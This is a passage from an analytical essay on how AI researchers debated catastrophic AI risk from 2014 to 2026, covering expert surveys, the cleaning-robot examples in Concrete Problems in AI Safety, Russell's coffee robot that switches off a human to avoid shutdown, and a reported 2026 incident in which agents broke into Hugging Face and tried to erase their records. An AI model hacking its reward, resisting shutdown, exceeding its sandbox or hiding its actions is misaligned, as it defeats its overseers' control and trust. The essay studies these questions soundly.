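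They also pointed out that Bostrom had asked about danger in a survey that included the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is better evidence than Etzioni's on the question in dispute, but it combines two very different outcomes. Slate Star Codex gives separate figures for the same group, 13 percent for a bad outcome and 8 percent for an existential catastrophe. The invitation, reproduced in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, said the results would go into Bostrom's book. It urged researchers to answer "even (or especially)" if they found the exercise misguided, but some sceptics probably still ignored it.

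Etzioni's poll was a crude measure even of timing. Anyone who thought superintelligence would probably take more than 25 years had to choose that option, whatever chance they gave to an earlier date. Suppose the 54 who chose it each saw a 20 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years, the 6 who chose an earlier date saw a 70 percent chance, and the 20 who said "never" saw none. The average chance would then be about 19 percent, not the 7.5 percent that the results seem to suggest. The option may also have hidden evidence for Etzioni's side, because according to Carmichael, many of the fellows would have said "several centuries" if they could.

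Very few of the fellows polled expected superintelligence soon, and a quarter rejected the idea outright. That counts against Musk's forecast of serious danger within ten years, but not against Bostrom's views. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Dafoe and Russell had compared Etzioni's results with those of the earlier survey in more detail and found them similar.

Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said scientists should assess claims about risk with data, which his article had offered. He did not address the objection that his data weren't about risk. By 2019, judging by the title AI Impacts cites, the article had a softer headline, which said most experts thought AI wasn't "as much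 of a threat as you might think".

### The survey of machine-learning authors

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had by then collected much better data, which they published in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 NIPS and ICML authors and got 352 replies, a rate of 21 percent. They offered payment, and their invitation didn't say the survey would ask about risk, so worried researchers had little extra reason to respond.

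They asked respondents to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20 percent for extremely good, 25 percent for good, 20 percent for neutral, 10 percent for bad, and 5 percent for extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. (Medians taken separately don't have to add up to 100.)

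They also showed respondents a passage from Russell's 2014 comment on Lanier, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces. The passage begins by setting consciousness aside, which made clear that the question was not about conscious robots, and it includes his point about omitted variables. The table gives the answers to two of the questions that followed.

| Does the argument point to an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it today, compared with other AI problems? | Share |
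|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, but 63 percent thought it was less valuable to work on now than other problems. That gap is what one would expect if Alexander's claim about timing were right. Low difficulty doesn't explain the gap, since only about a quarter of respondents considered the problem easier than others in AI.

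There are good reasons not to lean too hard on these numbers. Nearly four-fifths of the authors didn't answer. Those who did averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,500 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of those who didn't, so the survey underrepresents the sort of eminent researcher whom reporters call. But even if every author who didn't answer would have dismissed Russell's argument, the 70 percent who took it seriously would still amount to about 15 percent of everyone invited. (This assumes that the random subset who saw the question was typical of all who replied.)

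Respondents also read Russell's argument without a reply to it. Dietterich, who declined to take part in a later round, complained that "as in previous years" many questions came from an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Wording affected the answers. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task within 45 years, but an even chance of automating every occupation within 122 years, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks. People whose answers change that much don't have settled views, and their 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome is probably a rough guess. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, allowed that the 5 percent figure could be a misuse of small probabilities.

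### The sceptics' claim to represent the field

The survey doesn't support Popular Science or Etzioni's subtitle on the question of danger. Popular Science had claimed to speak for "genuine" AI researchers and had put those who were extremely concerned in "the extreme minority", and Etzioni's subtitle said that few experts believed AI was a threat. Half of those who answered the survey gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome on the scale of extinction, and 48 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, compared with 12 percent who wanted a lower one. The support for safety research is a little less striking than it sounds, because the survey's definition included work on making algorithms easier to interpret, which people could support for ordinary engineering reasons.

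Most AI researchers agreed with the vocal sceptics that the problem wasn't urgent, though Ng's view that the work wasn't productive yet was stronger than the majority's. Only 5 percent of respondents put Russell's problem among the most important in the field. I think Grace went too far in concluding that the survey had confirmed a perception that AI risk was now a mainstream concern and not just the worry of a "loud minority". Most respondents accepted that the problem was real, but that is much weaker than being concerned enough to work on it.

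Most of the 118 people who answered another question also thought that concern about AI rested largely on misunderstandings. They most often said that people overestimated current systems or underestimated how far away general AI was. Grace (2017) took this seriously as a correction to her own expectations, but she suspected that many researchers also misunderstood the people who were worried. They took for granted that nobody should worry about something decades away, so they assumed that anyone who was worried expected it soon. Etzioni had made the reverse inference when he took a researcher's distant date for AI as evidence that the researcher wasn't worried.

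A researcher who gave the median answer of 5 percent could honestly have told Naam that disaster was unlikely and Alexander that the risk deserved research, and so could have appeared on either list.

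## Technical safety papers and renewed rebuttals, 2016–2017

In June 2016, while researchers were still answering Grace's survey, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) offered a more practical version of the problem Russell had described. It outlined five kinds of accident that researchers could already study with ordinary machine-learning methods. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and John Schulman at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

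### The cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Its running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

- It might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They called this a negative side effect.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision, or hide so that nobody can tell it about new messes. This is reward hacking.
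- It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. People can't check every item, so it has to learn the difference from occasional checks, a problem called scalable oversight.
- It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. This is the problem of safe exploration.
- Habits that work in one place can do harm in another, which is called distributional shift. The robot might use harsh factory cleaners in an office, or wash a pet with soap because it has never seen one before.

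A separate penalty for each breakable object would probably leave something out, as Russell's point about omitted variables implies, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on changing the surroundings. If the penalty covers every difference from the room's starting state, the robot gains by stopping people from moving the chairs. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box.

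They also considered penalising influence, using a measure called empowerment, which is roughly the number of different outcomes an agent can reliably choose between, counted in bits. A robot that can put a cup in any of 1,024 places has 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A robot that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes has one bit. The penalty would therefore be ten times as large for the robot with the cup.

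Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided discussing superintelligence. They wrote that people can discuss accidents productively without "extreme scenarios", which can lead to imprecise speculation, and they cited two critics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had complained of this. But they didn't reject the larger worry. They expected the same problems to matter more as systems became more capable, and they cited the off-switch game and DeepMind's work on interruption.

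The acknowledgements give some idea of the paper's reception among machine-learning researchers. Legg, Sutskever and Norvig gave detailed feedback, and Jeff Dean and Ian Goodfellow were among those who discussed it with the authors. Norvig's help is the most interesting because he had argued the year before that adding AI doesn't fundamentally change the problem of designing systems safely. He could help with the paper without expecting an intelligence explosion. Helping with a draft doesn't imply endorsing it, and many of these people worked for the same companies as the authors. In 2024, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* still called the paper's list of five problems a commonly cited taxonomy, and compared three of them with real cases to find what such lists leave out.

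### Two readings of AlphaGo

In March 2016, three months before Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. They listed Go among the long-standing problems on which AI was making rapid progress, and wrote that such advances had brought both excitement and concern about the longer term. Bundy and Etzioni, by contrast, used AlphaGo as an example of how a brilliant program could be narrow or lack autonomy.

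AlphaGo had started from a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with none, and within three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky wrote that if a program could "waltz past all human knowledge of Go", he saw no strong reason why a general program couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning.

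These people interpreted the Go match in line with what they already believed, so their reactions are poor evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Grace's team sent out its survey two months after the match, so respondents' forecasts already reflected the result, but a single survey can't show how much those forecasts had changed.

### The Stanford panel

On 1 September 2016, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the report that so annoyed Russell. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin led the group of 17 that wrote it, which included Brooks, Etzioni, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the legal scholar Ryan Calo. Horvitz sat on the committee that set their task. The report found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

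The panel reasoned that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future. Existing systems did particular tasks, and each had taken years of specialised work. This was a better reason than the usual one about consciousness, because Omohundro's argument does depend on lasting goals. The panel was also right that the machines of 2016 lacked such goals.

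But the committee had asked about life in a typical North American city by 2030. Bostrom could have accepted everything the panel found about that period, because he was planning for superintelligence that might arrive only after 2050. A study of transport, schools and hospitals over 15 years can't support the remark that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, which applies far beyond 2030.

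Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the panel had decided in advance to give little weight to views it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced assessment from people at the heart of the field. That is a reasonable way to write a guide for city governments, but it means the report is good evidence of what the panel believed, not of how the argument for AI risk would have held up if the panel had examined it closely.

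The AI100 report warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear, the resulting mistakes could slow AI's development or drive it underground, and so hold up work on safety. There was already some evidence that fear could instead help safety work. The Future of Life Institute's grant programme, which Musk had paid for because he feared AI, supported Christiano's work on "Concrete Problems".

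### Zuckerberg and Musk

In July 2017 Musk warned a meeting of American state governors about AI. He complained that people wouldn't know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people", according to ITPro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI*. Soon afterwards Mark Zuckerberg said in a Facebook broadcast that he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called it "pretty irresponsible". On 25 July Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

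The exchange got a lot of attention but contained little argument. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again* (2017) suggested that Zuckerberg was answering the insult when he mentioned a prize that a Facebook paper had won at a computer-vision conference. The prize had no bearing on whether people could control a more capable machine. Musk's talk of killer robots repeated the image that had made researchers stop listening. The Next Web (2017) reported that Zuckerberg also said people need to be careful about how they build AI and what they use it for. LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, had already asked for precautions in stronger terms.

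Among researchers, Etzioni and Brooks took a position closer to Zuckerberg's. Etzioni argued in the New York Times on 1 September that AI was not an existential threat, and proposed rules for how people deploy it. The next day Brooks (2017) praised the article and contrasted it with "chicken little" calls to regulate research from people who "should know a little better". He named nobody, but Musk had been calling for oversight of AI since 2014.

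### Brooks's seven errors

Brooks made that remark at the start of an essay on his website about seven errors people make in predicting AI. MIT Technology Review published a version in October as "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions". Unlike in 2014, he addressed value misalignment directly.

Brooks quoted someone, whom he left anonymous "as an act of generosity", on the machine that turns everything into paper clips. The description fits Russell, since the person kept calling for mathematical proof that a machine's goals match people's. Brooks replied that no such paper-clip machine could exist, because a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had given it would also understand the problems it was causing them.

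In that passage Brooks, like Dietterich and Horvitz in 2015, gave no reason why a machine that understood what people wanted would act on it. He accepted that misaligned values could cause trouble on a small scale, as when websites keep advertising flights to someone who has already bought a ticket, which he blamed on "poorly designed evaluation functions". Brooks and Amodei and colleagues therefore agreed that designers write bad objectives, but Brooks thought greater intelligence would remove the problem. Amodei and colleagues thought an agent might have to be quite sophisticated before it could exploit its reward in a dangerous way, so progress could make the problem worse.

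Brooks called another of the errors "imagining magic". If someone handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, he wouldn't know its limits. He might suppose that it could run forever without charging or turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people treated future AI the same way. When he doubted its powers, they told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be, and he objected that nobody can refute a claim like that.

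This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes superintelligence would have unlimited abilities. But Brooks also asked whether Newton would guess that the phone could reach people anywhere in the world. He probably wouldn't, so ignorance can also lead people to expect too little. Yudkowsky used almost the same thought experiment for the opposite purpose, though neither version shows how powerful AI will be. He argued that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner couldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody yet knew.

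The other errors mostly concern timing. Brooks warned against assuming that recent progress would continue exponentially, since an exponential trend can "collapse suddenly when a physical limit is hit" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). He also pointed out that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. This was a useful test because people could check it later, and language models have since passed it. Brooks objected to how soon people expected AI's long-run effects, but he also expected people to underestimate those effects, as they had underestimated satellite navigation, which the American military nearly cancelled several times.

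### Chollet's bottlenecks

In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", published in November 2017, François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and isn't a quantity inside a brain that someone can turn up indefinitely. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and that a clever child who grows up without other people never learns to speak. He also pointed out that very clever adults don't take over the world, which suggested to him that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do.

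He also argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance across all possible problems. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, said he was "profoundly annoyed" by this use of a result he considered trivial. Yudkowsky explained the objection with coin tosses. Under an eighteenth-century rule, after m heads and n tails, the chance that the next toss is heads is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2). That is one half before any tosses and 99.9 percent after 1,000 heads in a row. If every possible sequence were equally likely, the rule would be useless, since tails would still be as likely as heads. But in the real world a coin that has landed heads 1,000 times in a row is almost certainly biased, so the rule works for many kinds of coin. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, a mind needs to be general only across the problems the world presents,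 and people are already general enough to have walked on the Moon.

Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is much stronger. He later said in AI Podcast's *François Chollet* that "no system exists in isolation", so improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. Suppose a research project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast would finish in just over 10 days, which is only about ten times faster, and no further increase in thinking speed could bring the total below 10 days. Chollet believed science already worked like this. He thought physicists had made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous 50 years, although they had far better tools.

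Yudkowsky agreed that bottlenecks exist but denied that they make the process safe. He guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast. In the example, that corresponds to waiting for about two days in every 100. At that rate, they would do a decade's work in about ten weeks. He also expected a clever machine to find ways around its bottlenecks.

Some of Yudkowsky's other replies were weaker. Chollet had claimed that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky answered with the growth of the world economy. That refutes the claim, but an economy growing by 3 percent a year takes 23 years to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion. AlphaGo Zero is also a poor test of Chollet's argument, because the rules of Go are the whole environment and the program could play as many games as its computers allowed without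 waiting for anything. A machine studying medicine would have to wait for patients to get better. How much AI research resembles Go in this respect was an open question in 2017, and Chollet's title claimed more than he could show.

### How far the agreement went

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who disliked the whole debate, also replied to Chollet in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but not its title, because he thought scientists used each advance to make the next one faster. He saw no use in describing algorithms as a new species. He still called the chance of people creating a technology that eventually destroys them "nontrivial", and wanted research on verifying that computer systems, whether Windows 10 or an AI algorithm, stay within set limits.

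So people with very different expectations did support some of the same work. Barak wanted verification, AI100's authors wanted research on safety and reliability, and Norvig helped with "Concrete Problems". Even the mathematical proofs that Russell wanted didn't divide people neatly by how worried they were. Brooks called them "a vain hope", since large teams couldn't prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers, and added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without a single theorem about them. Amodei and colleagues also thought that formal verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning. (Horses are less reassuring, as they never became better than people at building fences.)

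The two sides agreed mainly on experiments with systems that already existed. Anyone who expects mistakes to stay small and visible can study how to keep a robot from breaking a vase now, and put off work on the off switch until a machine shows signs of resisting it. Someone who thinks, as Bostrom did, that a capable machine might hide its aims has to solve the off-switch problem before building the machine. Their different views of the stakes therefore led to different research priorities, even when both sides could recommend the same paper.

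## Who changed position after 2017, and who did not

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three researchers usually credited with developing deep learning, changed their public position on AI risk in 2023. They said that language models, programs trained to predict text, had persuaded them that human-level AI was much closer than they had thought. Yann LeCun, the third, saw the same programs and disagreed, as did Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks. LeCun had already made much of his current case in 2019, when he, Bengio and Stuart Russell argued publicly about whether machines would try to protect themselves.

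### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun posted a link on Facebook to "Don't Fear the Terminator", the article in which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador traced the urge to dominate to evolution. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread that followed. A reader complained that LeCun had never addressed the argument that power and survival help with almost any goal, and Russell joined in with an example.

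He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has no built-in survival instinct or hatred of people. A human might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. If there is a 1 percent chance that the human will interfere, pressing the button raises the chance of coffee from 99 to 100 percent, so the best plan includes pressing it.

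Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 2 percent chance that somebody would destroy the robot, the robot would do better to leave the human alone. Russell answered that changing the numbers in a sum doesn't show that the original sum was wrong. Russell was right, since he had claimed only that harmful behaviour doesn't require built-in emotions. But a toy problem can't show how often real machines would face odds like these. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a forcefield and spare the humans. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

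LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligence and stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He said the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that goals a machine adopts as a means to an end are weaker than built-in ones, and gave the example of orangutans, which aren't social and don't try to dominate one another. He expected machines to be easier to govern than people because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while laws and schooling change a person's only indirectly.

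As an example of correcting a bad objective, LeCun said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his own point. LeCun had said that people would have to be extremely stupid to put the wrong objective into a very powerful machine, yet a competent company had done so with a system used by billions of people. The example supports Russell's view that skilled engineers deploy bad objectives and LeCun's view that they can fix them, though Facebook's software wasn't able to resist being corrected.

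Nobody in the thread announced a change of mind. Bengio, who moderated, thought the dispute was essentially about whether people could handle value misalignment. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing it and that Russell would not accept the remaining risk. LeCun conceded that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective and that people must be able to update it, but he still thought there was little risk of someone accidentally building a dangerously powerful machine whose objective couldn't be changed. Bengio wanted more research on teaching machines moral values, but he didn't expect such machines soon.

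### Why Bengio had looked away

Bengio explained his later change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023. He recalls reading a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and understanding the argument about misaligned machines intellectually, but not absorbing what it meant for his own career. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" from the possibility of catastrophe.

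He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He assumed society would enjoy many benefits from AI long before it became dangerous. Because he expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing programs, he doubted that anyone could yet design safety mechanisms for it. Ng and Legg had made a similar point about not knowing what future systems would be like.

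When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it did. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language and were "essentially passing the Turing test, at some statistical threshold", which he hadn't expected. (In Turing's test, a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation.) GPT-4, a model released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning. Bengio thought its designers had probably changed nothing fundamental and just used more computing power, longer training and more or better data.

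In 2016 he had told Knight that he wanted machines that could learn without labels and answer questions about any paragraph, and language models did much of this. In 2012 he had said that people should ask him again in ten years, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In 2023 he said with 90 percent confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043.

Bengio also adopted Hinton's argument, made in a talk at Cambridge that May, that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically be superhuman because digital computers can share what they learn. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second. At that rate, a small neural network with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each would take 13 years to read aloud, but an ordinary fast connection between computers can copy it in a couple of seconds. Thousands of copies can therefore study different things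 and combine the results. The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because many of those bits carry little knowledge, but the gap is too large for this to change the conclusion.

That spring he signed the open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. As he read more about safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In a TIME interview that August, he called his reaction to ChatGPT "visceral" and compared his situation to learning that he had been building a bomb.

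Bengio's account is unusually frank, but it is a recollection by someone explaining why he used to be wrong. He warns that biases probably still affect his thinking. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he would really like someone to convince him there is no need to worry.

### Hinton's dates

Hinton left Google in the same spring to speak freely. In an MIT Technology Review interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* reports his earlier estimate as "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That roughly matches what he told Bostrom in 2015, that he expected AI no sooner than 2070.

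Geoffrey Hinton changed his position because of the new language models, especially GPT-4. "Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now," he said, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, and he suggested projecting the same difference forward. MIT Sloan reported from a conference in May 2023 that he had long believed computer models were less powerful than the brain, but no longer did.

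Hinton came to expect the danger several decades sooner and became willing to do something about it, but his view on whether people could stay in control changed little. In 2015 he had already put himself in the "hopeless" camp and observed that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.

Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of the US Congress behind closed doors on 16 September 2026 (date from Fourlis, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026). He thought lawmakers had only about a year left to set limits, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and that this would get out of control unless people slowed down. He was describing the first part of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as already happening, but AI that helps engineers improve it is not yet a machine that improves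 itself without them.

Two months later Hinton spoke to European Union leaders at their summit in Dublin. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează* opened by attributing to him a warning that AI could take control within three years. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) makes clear that this estimate came from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and had lectured in Toronto that week. Hinton said he had been telling people that machines might surpass them within ten years, and then heard Christiano say it could happen in 18 months, which he called terrifying.

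If Hinton shortens his forecast because Christiano's alarmed him, a count of expert opinions should not treat the two forecasts as independent evidence. Hinton's main proposal doesn't depend on the exact date, though. He wants developers to show an independent body that an advanced model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must with a new medicine.

### The laboratories and the calls to slow down

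On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed first. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who by then headed the AI company Anthropic, also signed.

Signing this statement is better evidence of a person's views on AI risk than signing the open letter of January 2015, which did not mention extinction. Altman had already written the same thing three months before he approached Musk about starting a laboratory. Hassabis had previously said only that dangerous systems were decades away. But the statement gave no probability or date, and it covered people misusing AI as well as machines escaping control.

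In September 2026 Amodei called for the companies to slow the race to build the most advanced models, because they might lose control of those models. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also names Altman among the industry leaders whose concerns prompted the debate about slowing down. Their calls are better evidence of concern than a signature, since a slower race could cost their companies money. However, asking for a common slowdown costs a company less than stopping alone.

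The two sides once agreed on more. *Book Review* reports that the chapter on the AI debate in *Human Compatible* ends with a joke in which sceptics and believers propose the same things in a different order. Both say that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, and that a couple of bright people should start on the problem. By 2026, Hinton wanted governments to restrain AI companies, while LeCun opposed even slowing them down.

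### LeCun's case in 2026

LeCun left Facebook's parent company, Meta, and now runs AMI Labs, which is trying to build a different kind of AI. On the day Hinton briefed Congress, LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) explains his alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture. Instead of learning to predict the next word, as a language model does, LeCun's system would build an internal representation of its surroundings and predict how they will change, so that it could learn how the physical world works.

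LeCun still thinks an intelligence greater than ours will probably emerge, but not within three years, which is compatible with the ten years Hinton had been giving. Much of their disagreement is therefore about control, as it was between LeCun and Russell in 2019, and pointing out the flaws of language models doesn't settle it. Alliancy's reporter noted that if LeCun is right about the technology, the systems people should worry about are the ones he intends to build.

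In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current systems only reproduce knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Those are large exceptions, because AI researchers spend much of their time on both. He added that an all-powerful machine can't suddenly appear, because AI develops gradually in many fields. That is an argument against an intelligence explosion, but people could also lose control to machines that improved slowly.

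The hardest test of LeCun's position came that July, when OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also tried to erase the records of what they had done. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed OpenAI for "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He called such incidents totally preventable.

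He may be right about the sandboxes, but his explanation weakens the position he took in 2019. He argued then that only very incompetent people would build powerful machines without proper safeguards. Now he was describing one of the world's leading laboratories in roughly those terms. The fact that the agents were following instructions does not help his case either. Omohundro's chess robot also follows its instructions, and nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to hide the evidence. However, people discovered the break-in and responded to it, so it was not the kind of irreversible failure that Bostrom described.

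LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was a good reason at the time to think Russell's toy problem was remote from practice, but it is a much weaker reason now.

### Ng, Brooks and Etzioni

Ng replied to the 2023 statement on Twitter that he wanted AI to develop faster because it would help people survive pandemics, climate change and asteroids. Those benefits matter, but they don't change how likely AI is to cause a disaster itself. Soon afterwards, he and Hinton recorded a conversation in which they agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks. They also agreed that language models understand the world to some extent, so Ng's doubts about extinction don't depend on sharing LeCun's low opinion of the models.

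On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about technologies including self-driving cars and AI, and promised to score himself every year until 2050, when he would be 95. In a 2023 interview with IEEE Spectrum, he applied his old distinction between performance and competence to GPT-4.

Oren Etzioni proposed warning signs in MIT Technology Review in 2020, calling them canaries after the birds miners used to detect gas. They included programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test. He expected people to have ample time to design off switches after one of these milestones was reached. A full Turing test couldn't serve as a canary because a machine would pass it too late for the warning to be useful.

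One of the limited tests is to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in the sentence about the ball and the Styrofoam table that Bart Selman had credited to Etzioni. Language models can now do this. If Bengio was right in 2023 that the best of them were also more or less passing the Turing test, this canary collapsed at about the same time as the event it was meant to warn of. The other canaries have held up better. Driverless taxis operate in some cities but can't go everywhere a human driver can, and patients still rely on human doctors. Etzioni could also argue that fooling people in casual conversation isn't a proper Turing test.

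He was sceptical, but he said what would change his mind. Thomas Dietterich also remained critical of how others framed the subject, as his complaint about the later rounds of Grace's survey showed.

### Scoring the forecasts

By November 2026, some of the earlier claims about the speed of progress could be checked. Warnings should be checked in the same way as reassurances, so the table includes Musk and Legg.

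| Forecast | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Musk, 2014: something seriously dangerous within five years, ten at most | The ten years ended in 2024 without a disaster, though the wording is vague |
| AAAI fellows, 2016: none of 80 expected superintelligence within 10 years | Correct |
| AAAI fellows, 2016: 54 of 80 expected it in more than 25 years | Open until 2041 |
| Legg, 2011: a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Open |
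| Ng, 2015: human-level AI hundreds or thousands of years away, with "I don't know" | Open, but his main evidence is out of date |
| Hinton, 2015: no sooner than 2070 | Open, but Hinton abandoned it in 2023 |

The fellows in Etzioni's poll have the best record so far. Ng's forecast has held up less well than the table can show. In 2015 he cited the poor quality of machine translation as evidence, and he expected human-level AI to need very different methods. Language models use some newer ideas, but they are still neural networks. They learn mostly from unlabelled text, so the shortage of labelled data that he stressed has mattered less than he expected.

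None of this proves that human-level AI is close, and how far the language models should move a forecast depends on a person's other beliefs. Suppose someone gave human-level AI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2040, and thought machines were three times as likely to master language by 2023 if it would arrive by 2040 as if it wouldn't. After seeing GPT-4, that person should raise the estimate to (0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8), or about 43 percent. Someone who thinks mastering language is equally likely either way should stay at 20 percent. Bengio and Hinton reasoned more like the first person and LeCun more like the second, so all three could respond sensibly to the same programs and still reach very different forecasts.

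The same calculation shows why a person can become much more worried without hearing a new argument about control. If human-level AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the first person's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from human-level AI that arrives by 2040 rises from 2 percent to more than 4 percent. The 10 percent stays the same, and GPT-4's skill with language gives little reason to change it.

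No one can yet check whether claims about catastrophe are right. Bostrom and LeCun both expected people to remain in control of machines less capable than themselves, so people's continued control doesn't favour either man's view. Bengio and Hinton's change of mind shows that the evidence could persuade two very well-informed people who had professional reasons to resist it, but they could still be wrong. LeCun's latest forecast, that no superior intelligence will appear within three years, can be checked in September 2029.

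## Why researchers dismissed the claims: the explanations tested

People who think the risk from AI is real have offered several explanations for why so many AI researchers dismissed it. Some are reasons a researcher would give openly, such as believing that human-level AI was far off. Others are motives a researcher might hide or fail to notice, such as fear for the field's funding. Several could be true of the same person, but each can be tested by comparing its predictions with what researchers said and did.

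### The published accounts

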